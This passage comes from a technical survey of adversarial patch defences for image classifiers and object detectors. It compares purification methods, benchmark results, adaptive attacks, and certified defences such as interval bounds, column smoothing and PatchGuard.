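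The lesson about testing therefore applies to both threat models, even though the cleaning methods transfer badly. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) did not follow it in *DefensiveDR*, which projects images into fewer dimensions to remove patches and raised accuracy under attack from 38.8% to 66.2%. They assert in their threat model that knowing about the defence will not help the attacker. However, the method is tuned to keep between 90% and 99% of the image's information, so its output may stay close to its input, and BPDA works well when the two are close.

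The same pattern also appears in AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that, with JPEG compression as the defence, an agent's accuracy on web-shop pages was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise as the defence, accuracy fell similarly, from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### The 2025 benchmark for object detectors

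Most recent work on removing patches concerns object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The attacks produced 94 types of patch, and adding these to photographs gave 94,000 test images. Two of the defences offer certificates. For the other nine, the table shows average precision for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them. Without a defence, the average was 30.7.

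| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Blocks that a generative model finds unusual | 76.5 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Regions unrelated to their surroundings | 76.1 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 75.9 | 0.46 s |
| Local gradients smoothing | Sharp changes in brightness | 71.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Patches, using a trained detector | 63.1 | 0.06 s |
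| SAC | Patch outlines, using a trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy | 58.9 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal features | 56.7 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Regions that a diffusion model restores inconsistently | 56.2 | 12.2 s |

These patches were optimised against the detectors but not the defences, and under those conditions local gradients smoothing still beats several newer methods. Locating patches accurately also does not guarantee a good defence. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

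Defences that learn what patches look like can fail on unfamiliar ones. SAC scored 4.2 against one kind of patch designed for clothing, and 71.3 after retraining on the benchmark's more varied patches, which did not include that kind. Adyolo improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same clothing patches, so varied training data does not always solve the problem.

#### Why PAD held up and SAC did not

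In the benchmark's adaptive tests, attackers easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. SAC relies on a network trained to outline patches, and attackers can use that network's gradients to search for a patch it will miss. PAD uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose model that divides images into regions, and compares the meaning of those regions. According to the benchmark, this complicated process makes it hard to obtain useful gradients.

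PAD may have resisted attack only because the methods tried did not work well on it, and a better attack might still fool it. Local gradients smoothing also resisted a gradient attack until Chiang and colleagues found a better way to compute the gradient. PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image. In photographs of printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches, and several defences that scored lower in digital tests did better.

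Jedi and Zmask resisted adaptive attacks for a different reason. Jedi detects patches by their high entropy and Zmask by the very strong internal features they produce. In the benchmark, suppressing these properties also weakened the patch. Better gradients should not help an attacker much if the attack depends on the property that the defence detects. But this trade-off does not always hold, since Jedi had failed badly against one adaptive attack in a 2024 test on image classifiers.

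### Adapting diffusion purification to patches

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model to defend against norm-bounded attacks. It adds enough Gaussian noise to the image to mask the attacker's faint changes, then uses the model to remove both. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) report that methods of this kind still lead robustness benchmarks, though they are slow and the low noise levels they use limit their robustness.

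These benchmark results are hard to interpret because strong attacks on diffusion purification take a lot of computation. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works well against JPEG compression and simple filters because they barely change a clean image. Diffusion models change it much more, so BPDA's gradient approximation becomes inaccurate. Attacks work better when they compute gradients through the entire denoising process, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that compute these gradients in segments to save memory.

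*Keep It Real* (2025) used this method to attack a weaker purifier that ran only nine denoising steps. After 100 rounds of PGD, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The attack could process only 16 images a day on one high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why such tests are rare. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, and describes purification defences as particularly vulnerable when attackers have accurate gradients.

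#### Why DiffPure leaves the patch in place

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, found no noise level at which DiffPure worked against patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, levels of 0.15 and 0.5 left the patch in place, while levels of 0.7 and 0.9 destroyed the picture's structure. This is to be expected, since a patch's large changes take far more noise to drown out than faint ones.

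When a diffusion model repeatedly denoised the same image at an intermediate noise level, the results agreed on most of the picture but differed at the patch. Wei and colleagues used this finding to locate patches in their defence, DIFFender. It adds noise at a level of 0.5 and denoises the image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. It averages the difference between the two results over three repetitions and marks the areas where the difference is large. A diffusion model then fills in the marked region from its surroundings.

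The first version, *DIFFender* (2023), already saved time by using a single denoising step to find the patch and running the full process only if that step found one. Wei and colleagues tuned the prompts on eight attacked images. Most of the benefit comes from finding the patch. Blanking the marked region alone gave 84.0% accuracy under an adaptive version of Brown and colleagues' attack, and filling it in raised this to 88.3%.

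The table compares the defences on Inception-v3 against adaptive attacks based on BPDA, with patches that cover 5% of the image. Wei and colleagues used 512 images that the undefended network classified correctly, so that network's clean accuracy is 100%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8.2% |
| JPEG compression | 48.8% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
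| Digital watermarking | 87.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.9% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |

DiffPure's low scores are more informative than the other defences' high scores, because it failed even against an attack poorly suited to diffusion models. Local gradients smoothing kept more than half its accuracy here, but its accuracy fell to 14% with a smaller patch when Chiang and colleagues computed its gradient directly. SAC also did well, although it was easy to bypass in the detector benchmark. BPDA is bad at approximating steps like DIFFender's full restoration process, so an attack with exact gradients could lower DIFFender's scores too.

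DIFFender worked well on classifiers, though its accuracy depended on patch size and fell to 56.6% when the patch covered 15% of the image. On detectors, it had the lowest average precision in the 2025 benchmark, but its random noise made it harder to attack adaptively than NutNet.

#### Regenerating the whole image

Later methods changed how the diffusion model finds the patch. *DiffPAD* (2024) needs no text prompts or tuning. It shrinks the image, then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. The restoration error tends to grow with patch size, which helps the defence set its threshold and search for the patch with a sliding window. The diffusion model then fills in the area found by the search.

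*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) regenerates the whole image before locating the patch. It divides the image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard and uses a diffusion model to fill in the white squares from the black ones, then the black from the white. Together, the new squares form a complete image. The defence then measures how much each pixel has changed, splits the pixels into high-change and low-change groups, and replaces only the high-change group. It may replace harmless areas too, but with plausible new content instead of black pixels.

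DisPatch raised average precision across three detectors from 68.6 to 89.3 against attacks that hide people, compared with 87.2 for PAD. Average precision on clean images rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1. DisPatch was less successful against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, cutting the success rate of untargeted attacks from 42.4% to 24.8%, about the same as NutNet. It took 0.32 seconds to process each image, which Ma and colleagues consider too slow for some uses, such as self-driving cars, but suitable for reviewing surveillance footage.

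The adaptive attack on DisPatch also tried to make the patch look the same after regeneration, so that it would not be replaced. This conflicted with fooling the detector and made the patches much weaker. On one detector, DisPatch scored 90.3 under the ordinary attack and between 90.4 and 90.8 under the adaptive versions. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on it. These results show that one strategy failed, but not whether an attacker could do better by optimising the detector's output on the cleaned image.

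### Masking combined with norm-bounded training

A cleaning step can also make norm-bounded training useful against patches. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly an image varies at each place and at several scales. Adversarial patches and garment-wide adversarial textures vary more strongly than ordinary image regions at most of these scales. The defence blurs every region where the variation exceeds a threshold at any scale, then passes the image to a detector trained on L_∞ attacks.

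Earlier frequency-based defences against norm-bounded attacks mostly removed fine detail. Zhang and colleagues consider them unlikely to remove patches, which contain larger blocks of colour. Their own defence combines blurring with a detector trained on altered images. A strong pattern triggers the blurring, and one faint enough to avoid it is closer to the changes the detector has trained on. Under adaptive attacks designed for this defence, they report a 21.73% improvement in average precision over earlier methods.

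In Wu and colleagues' tests, L_∞ training alone did little against stickers and eyeglass frames, but here the blurring limits the strength of any pattern that survives it. The protection therefore depends on setting the threshold low enough that surviving patterns resemble the attacks used in training, but high enough to leave ordinary clothing and backgrounds unchanged.

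## Certificates carried over from norm-bounded work: interval bounds and randomised smoothing

Chiang and colleagues certified networks against patches by adapting interval bound propagation, which was already used to certify them against norm-bounded attacks. The method needed only a small change, but it certified few images. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many altered copies of the image, needed a different kind of alteration before it could certify networks against patches. That version now works with large networks on ImageNet.

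### Interval bound propagation

For every number inside a network, interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value that no attack in the threat model can get past. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it against L_∞ attacks. Each pixel value x starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, which has centre x and radius ε. A linear layer multiplies its inputs z by weights W and adds a constant b. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

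μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds are then μ' − r' and μ' + r'. Convolutions are linear layers too, so the same formulas apply. Most networks follow each linear layer with an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

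Suppose ε is 0.1 and a unit subtracts a pixel value of 0.2 from another of 0.5. The output has centre 0.3 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The radii add because the attacker can push the two pixels in opposite directions.

At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label's score is higher in every comparison, no attack within the budget can change the answer. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as running the network twice.

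The intervals are often wider than necessary because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but the formulas give an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final intervals can be too wide to prove anything.

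Gowal and colleagues trained the network so that its intervals stay narrow. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst-case scores, in which the correct label gets its lowest score and the others get their highest. They started training with ε at 0 and raised it slowly to keep training stable. They also merged the last layer with the comparison between labels, which makes the intervals somewhat tighter.

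On CIFAR-10 with an L_∞ budget of 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet images downsampled to 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy reached only 6.1%, even with a smaller budget of 1/255.

### The patch version

Chiang and colleagues kept the layer formulas the same but changed the starting intervals. Inside the patch, every value gets the interval from 0 to 1. Outside it, the lower and upper bounds both equal the actual pixel value.

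For a patch at position l, let m_y(l) be the lowest score of the correct label minus the highest score of a wrong label y. The attacker chooses the position, so the certificate uses the worst one:

m_y = min over l of m_y(l).

If m_y is positive for every wrong label, no patch of that size can change the answer.

A convolution filter that lies entirely inside the patch gets an interval about 16 times as wide as it would under an L_∞ budget of 8/255, since each input has radius 0.5 instead of 0.031, while a filter that doesn't touch the patch gets an exact value. Later layers combine neighbouring results, so the uncertainty spreads through the network.

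#### Training on a few positions

A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and each needs its own set of intervals. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest network on all of them would take about 360 hours. They tried two ways to train on fewer positions. One picks positions at random. The other trains a second network to predict m_y(l) for every position and label, and picks positions where the prediction is low. The table shows results for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, with the figures for small networks averaged over three architectures.

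| Positions used per training image | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Small | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | Small | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 random | Small | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | Small | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20 random | Large | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |
| 20 guided | Large | 47.6% | 29.6% | 23.8 |

For a small network, training on every patch position gave the best certificates. But the two shortcuts, which train on only some positions, saved enough computation for Chiang and colleagues to train a larger network, which did better still. Guiding the choice of positions made little difference. The certificates remain valid with either shortcut because the final check still covers every position.

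The network that reached 30.3% had a clean accuracy of only 47.8%, although the same architecture can otherwise reach about 89%. Training the network to have narrow intervals caused most of the loss, and loose intervals explain only a little of the weak certified result. In a separate comparison, certified accuracy was 24.9% and accuracy under a gradient attack was 29.1%, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most about four points more.

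A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it. Chiang and colleagues also checked other shapes of about 25 pixels, including some that don't fit inside the square. Certified accuracy was 25.1% for rectangles and between 29.0% and 30.7% for lines, diamonds and parallelograms, although they had trained the network only on squares.

#### Sparse attacks and the limits of intervals

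For sparse attacks, trying every set of pixels is out of the question. Chiang and colleagues instead changed the bound at the first layer. A pixel value can change by at most 1, so an attacker who changes k pixels can shift a unit's output by at most

the sum of the k largest values of |w|,

where the w are that unit's weights. Later layers use the ordinary formulas.

This bound lets the attacker choose a different set of k pixels for each unit, which no real attacker can do. It overestimates the attacker most when filters are small. In a greyscale picture, a 3 × 3 filter covers nine pixels, so the bound would give an attacker with ten pixels complete control of every filter at once. Enlarging the filters to 11 × 11 helped, but a simple fully connected network did better, with 25.6% certified accuracy for ten changed pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for the convolutional network.

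Chiang and colleagues thought their patch certificate was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The number of possible patch positions grows with the area of the image, and there are about 48 times as many for a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image as for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. Sampling positions reduces the computation in training but not in the final check. The intervals also widen over more layers in larger networks. Gowal and colleagues' 6.1% suggests that this widening would remain a problem even without a search over positions.

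### Gaussian smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use randomised smoothing to build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f, without tracking bounds through the network. For a given image, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

If f returns the top label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every change with an L_2 size below

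R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A probability of 84% gives a radius of about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. Adding a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. The classifier that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the top label falls from p to

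Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the argument needs no information about how f works.

Cohen and colleagues could therefore use a full-size ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which no other certified defence of the time could do. They certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Larger radii required noisier models, and clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

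#### The limit on the radius

Nobody can run f on every possible noise pattern, so p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the best available bound is

p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

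With σ = 1, that radius allows a full change to 14 values, or fewer than five colour pixels. A 5 × 5 patch contains 75 values and can produce an L_2 change of up to 8.7, and a 32 × 32 patch can produce up to 55.4. Certifying a radius of 55.4 with the same number of samples would take noise with a standard deviation of about 14.5, which would leave nothing of a picture whose values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Keeping σ at 1 would instead require a number of samples more than 600 digits long.

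A better proof would not help either, because Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius is the largest possible if p is all that is known about f. For every change beyond it, some classifier with the same p gives a different answer. The fact that a patch is local doesn't help, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. A change of a given L_2 size shifts the noise distribution equally far whether the change is confined to one corner or covers the image. These limits fit the low accuracy of smoothed networks in Wu and colleagues' eyeglass-frame tests, where the change could be far larger than any certified radius.

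### Hiding pixels instead of adding noise

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, defend a classifier by keeping k randomly chosen pixels, hiding the rest, classifying what remains and taking a vote over many such selections. A change to a hidden pixel, however large, does not affect the classification of that selection.

The network has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store each value s as the pair (s, 1 − s). This makes black (0, 1) and white (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which does not correspond to any real colour.

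Suppose the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them. A random selection contains at least one changed pixel with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. If a selection contains no changed pixel, the network sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack and gives the same label. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the vote by at most Δ. If the top label has a share p, it is certain to keep its majority whenever

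p − Δ > 0.5.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels at a time. The smoothed classifier had about 97% clean accuracy, and its certificates covered changes to at least eight pixels for more than half of the test images. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered changes to 16 pixels.

How ablation compares with sparse interval bounds depends on the dataset. In Chiang and colleagues' comparison with ten changed pixels, ablation certified 45.0% of CIFAR-10 images and the interval method 25.6%. On MNIST, ablation certified 29.2% and the interval method 86.8%.

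#### From random pixels to columns

A patch is a sparse attack on neighbouring pixels, so random ablation also provides a certificate against patches, but a poor one. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch changes 25 of 1,024 pixels, and a random selection of 128 pixels includes at least one of them with probability Δ ≈ 0.966. Certification requires a label's vote share to exceed 0.5 + Δ, which is impossible here. It becomes possible only if the network receives at most 27 pixels, which brings Δ below one half.

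When Levine and Feizi kept 25 pixels, Δ was about 0.465, so the top label needed more than 96.5% of the vote, and they certified 13.3% of the images. When they kept 50 pixels, the certified accuracy was zero.

In 2020, Levine and Feizi instead kept pixels that lie next to each other. Their column smoothing shows the network one vertical strip at a time. A strip that runs past the right edge continues from the left edge, so an image that is w pixels wide has w strips. If the strips have width s and the patch has width m, the patch touches

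m + s − 1

of them. On CIFAR-10 with s = 4 and m = 5, that is 8 of 32, or 25%. Each strip contains 4 × 32 = 128 pixels, the same number that was useless when chosen at random.

The gain comes entirely from how few votes a patch can affect, since the strips are no easier to classify than scattered pixels. Clean accuracy was 83.8% both with columns of 128 pixels and with 125 random pixels.

#### Counting the votes

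In the worst case, the attacker turns all 8 affected votes from the correct label to its closest rival. The correct label loses 8 votes and the rival gains 8, so the lead shrinks by 16. If "ship" has 25 votes and "truck" has 7, the attack can change the count to 17 against 15, and "ship" still wins.

With 24 votes against 8, the attack could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi settle by a fixed order of the labels. A lead of 16 is therefore enough if the correct label comes before its rival in that order; otherwise it must be 17. A strip may also vote for several labels or none, depending on which scores pass a threshold, but the attacker can still add or remove only one vote per label in each affected strip.

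Wider strips give the network more of the image to classify from, but they also let the patch affect more votes. The table shows this for 5 × 5 patches on the CIFAR-10 validation images.

| Strip width | Votes exposed, of 32 | Lead needed, if ties favour the correct label | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
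| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A patch of side m touches (m + s − 1)² blocks of side s, so with 12 × 12 blocks a 5 × 5 patch affects 256 of 1,024 votes. This is 25%, the same share as with strips of width 4, and each block contains slightly more pixels than such a strip. Blocks nevertheless gave slightly lower certified accuracy, 56.1% at best, and took about 28 times as long to evaluate.

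The votes also determine which patch sizes cannot change the prediction for a particular image. A lead of 28 with strips of width 4 covers every patch up to 11 × 11, even if the defender planned for a different size. The best strip width on CIFAR-10 didn't seem to depend on the patch size, so one trained network can be used for many sizes.

#### Exact and statistical certificates

Column smoothing on CIFAR-10 has only 32 possible strips, so the defender can classify all of them and count the votes, which makes the certificate exact. Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, and random ablation can choose 45 of 784 pixels in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways, too many to classify. Both methods must therefore rely on samples, and each of their certificates has a small chance of being false.

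Sampling also lowers certified accuracy. When Levine and Feizi estimated the column votes from random samples, their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.4%, about seven points below the exact count. Part of the difference is estimation error. The rest comes from a cautious rule, which Cohen and colleagues also used, that treats every vote not cast for the top label as a vote for a single rival. With an exact count, the defender knows how the other votes are divided, so this rule is unnecessary. The exact method is also much faster because it runs the network only 32 times, while random ablation runs it between 10,000 and 100,000 times.

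On CIFAR-10, column smoothing achieved 57.6% certified accuracy, compared with 30.3% for Chiang and colleagues' method against patches of the same size. Its clean accuracy was also 36 points higher, and training took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 15.4. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 13.9% against 42 × 42 patches. The strips there were 25 pixels wide, so a patch could affect 66 votes, and the correct label needed a lead of about 132 votes to be certified.

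### Smoothed vision transformers

The certified accuracy of column smoothing depends on how well the network can recognise an object from a narrow strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the voting rule but replaced Levine and Feizi's ResNets with vision transformers. ResNets are convolutional and combine information across the image gradually, through many layers that also process the hidden pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token exchange information with every other at each layer. Salman and colleagues could drop the tokens from fully hidden squares.

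They tested 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet. ViT-S is similar in size to ResNet-50, and ViT-B to the wide ResNet.

| Network | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
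| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

Part of the improvement over Levine and Feizi's original result came from stopping training at the right moment, which Salman and colleagues found also helped ResNets. But at similar sizes, switching from a ResNet to a transformer still added 10 to 13 points of certified accuracy. ViT-B also beat PatchGuard's 26.0%, which was already an improvement on column smoothing.

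Doubling the strip width to 37 exposed 68 votes to the patch instead of 50, but certified accuracy hardly changed, apparently because better votes made up for the larger number at risk. Clean accuracy was 73.2%, only three points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, which removes much of the earlier objection to certified patch defences. The defence is still slow, though. Even with only every tenth strip, ViT-B took nearly five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50.

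On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 90.8% clean accuracy and 67.6% certified accuracy against 4 × 4 patches, compared with 83.9% and 56.2% for Levine and Feizi's method.

Later smoothing defences, including ViP (2022) and CrossCert (2024), continued to combine partial views with vision transformers. *MRCert* (2026) still uses CrossCert's version as its state-of-the-art smoothing baseline. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the original column and block methods for lower clean accuracy, slow predictions and assumptions about the size and placement of the patch. Transformers have eased the first two problems. The third comes from the threat model, since counting exposed votes requires a limit on what the attacker can cover.

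### Current norm-bounded certificates

Research on L_2 certificates has moved partly from smoothing to Lipschitz-bounded networks, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain in a tutorial. A network with Lipschitz constant K can't change its output by more than K times the change in its input. If the top label leads the next one by a margin M, the answer is therefore safe within an L_2 radius of

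M / (√2 K).

The designer builds each layer so that its constant is at most 1, which makes K at most 1 for the whole network. Training then has to produce large margins. The certificate takes a single run of the network and is exact, like the column certificate.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained the largest such networks, with up to two billion parameters, in *LipNeXt* (2026), and reported the best ImageNet results so far for this type of network. The table lists these results alongside L_∞ certificates collected in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) and the patch results above.

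| Attack covered | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2, 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| L_2, 108/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| L_∞, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| L_∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 48.9–52.0% | 35.3% |
| 4 × 4 patch | CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 67.6% |
| L_2, 36/255 | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| L_2, 1 | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 32 × 32 patch | ImageNet | 73.2% | 38.2% |

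Patch sizes and norm budgets can't be compared on a common scale, so the rows don't show which problem is easier, but they do show that patch certificates no longer lag behind norm-bounded ones. On ImageNet, the smoothed transformer from 2021 has much higher clean accuracy than the 2026 Lipschitz models. Statistical certificates are still competitive under L_2. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1, well above the exact 22.4%, though on only 500 images.

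Progress under L_∞ has been slower. The 35.3% at 8/255 is only about three points above Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result. It may not be the record, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at that budget. Even so, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval bounds at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

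*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that an L_2 certificate can also cover an L_∞ attack. Changing each of n values by at most ε produces an L_2 change of at most ε√n. On CIFAR-10, covering a budget of 8/255 therefore requires an L_2 radius of about 1.74, roughly four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. Patches are even harder to cover. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 is already an L_2 change of 1, so a certificate at 108/255, or about 0.42, doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch.

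Transformers have greatly improved patch certificates but have been of little use for Lipschitz ones. The attention step, in which tokens exchange information, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Column smoothing doesn't have this problem because its proof depends only on vote counts, not on the network's internal workings.

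The column certificate gives no protection against norm-bounded attacks, because a faint change to the whole image reaches every strip. All 32 votes could change, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the prediction. Levine and Feizi tried an L_∞ attack on their column-smoothed CIFAR-10 network and found that the network was somewhat less accurate under attack than an undefended one.

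## Certificates that rely on the damage being local: small receptive fields and masking

Column smoothing works because a patch touches only a few strips of the image. But it must run the network once per strip, and each strip contains little of the picture. Later defences use the same fact more efficiently. PatchGuard takes all its local predictions from a single run of a network and discards the most suspicious ones. PatchCleanser hides parts of the image from an ordinary classifier and compares the resulting predictions. Both have proofs covering every patch up to a size the defender sets in advance.

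### How few features a patch can reach

Xiang and colleagues built PatchGuard on BagNet to avoid ResNet-50's image-wide receptive fields. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had designed to make classifiers easier to interpret. It replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't mix neighbouring positions, so the receptive field grows more slowly from layer to layer. In BagNet-17, each local feature depends on a square of only 17 × 17 pixels.

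The number of features that a patch can reach follows from the geometry. Along one side of the image, let each receptive field be r pixels wide, and let neighbouring fields start s pixels apart (the stride). A patch p pixels wide overlaps a field whenever the field starts at one of p + r − 1 positions. Only every s-th position is the start of a field, so the patch touches at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

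fields per side, where the brackets mean rounding up. BagNet-17 has a stride of 8, so for a 32-pixel patch w is 48/8 = 6. An image of 224 × 224 pixels produces 26 × 26 = 676 local features, and the patch can change at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them, or about 5%. With a stride of 1, the formula gives the number of strips that a patch exposes in column smoothing.

### Robust masking

When a classifier averages local scores, a few corrupted features can still decide the result if their scores are extreme. PatchGuard therefore replaces the average with a form of secure aggregation called robust masking. For each label, it sets negative local scores to zero, slides a 6 × 6 window over the grid of scores, and removes the scores in the window with the highest sum. This window may differ between labels. PatchGuard then adds up each label's remaining scores and predicts the label with the highest total.

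This puts the attacker in a dilemma: large scores for a wrong label attract the mask, and small ones achieve little. Let t be a wrong label's total score outside the window that the patch controls, and e the score that the attacker creates inside it. The defence removes the highest-scoring window, whose score e' is at least e. The wrong label's final score is therefore

t + e − e' ≤ t.

Suppose a wrong label has 40 points outside the patch's window, 8 of them in the highest-scoring window the patch doesn't touch. If the attacker adds 100 points in the patch's window, the defence removes all 100 and 40 remain. If the attacker adds only 7 points to avoid the mask, the defence removes the 8-point window instead, and 39 remain.

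The attacker can also lower the correct label's scores inside the patch's window, but only to zero. The defence then removes the correct label's best remaining window, even though the evidence there is genuine. In the worst case, the correct label keeps only its score outside both windows. If that score is still higher than t for every wrong label, wherever the patch is, no patch of the given size can change the answer. A 6 × 6 window has 21 × 21 = 441 positions in the grid, but checking them all takes little computation because every check uses scores from one run on the clean image.

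The defence removes a window from every image, attacked or not. This barely lowers accuracy on clean images, because they usually have evidence for their label in many places. On ImageNette, BagNet-17 had 95.9% accuracy without masking and an average of 95.8% with a 6 × 6 window removed. Xiang and colleagues also tried masking only when one window held more than a set share of a label's total score. With a threshold of 60%, the defence masked almost no clean images, and clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point. But an attacker could then keep each window's share just below the threshold, and certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image fell from 86.7% to 38.7%.

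#### Certified accuracy and its price

The table shows results for square patches that cover 2% of the image.

| Defence | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard with column strips | 92.1% | 79.9% | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| Column smoothing | 92.1% | 79.1% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
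| Clipped BagNet | 94.9% | 60.9% | 49.5% | 7.1% |

On ImageNet, PatchGuard's accuracy on clean images was more than 21 points below the 76.1% of an undefended ResNet-50. Nearly all of this loss comes from the small receptive fields, since BagNet-17 without a defence reached only 56.5%. It is hard to distinguish a thousand classes using squares of 17 × 17 pixels. With the ten classes of ImageNette, the loss was under five points.

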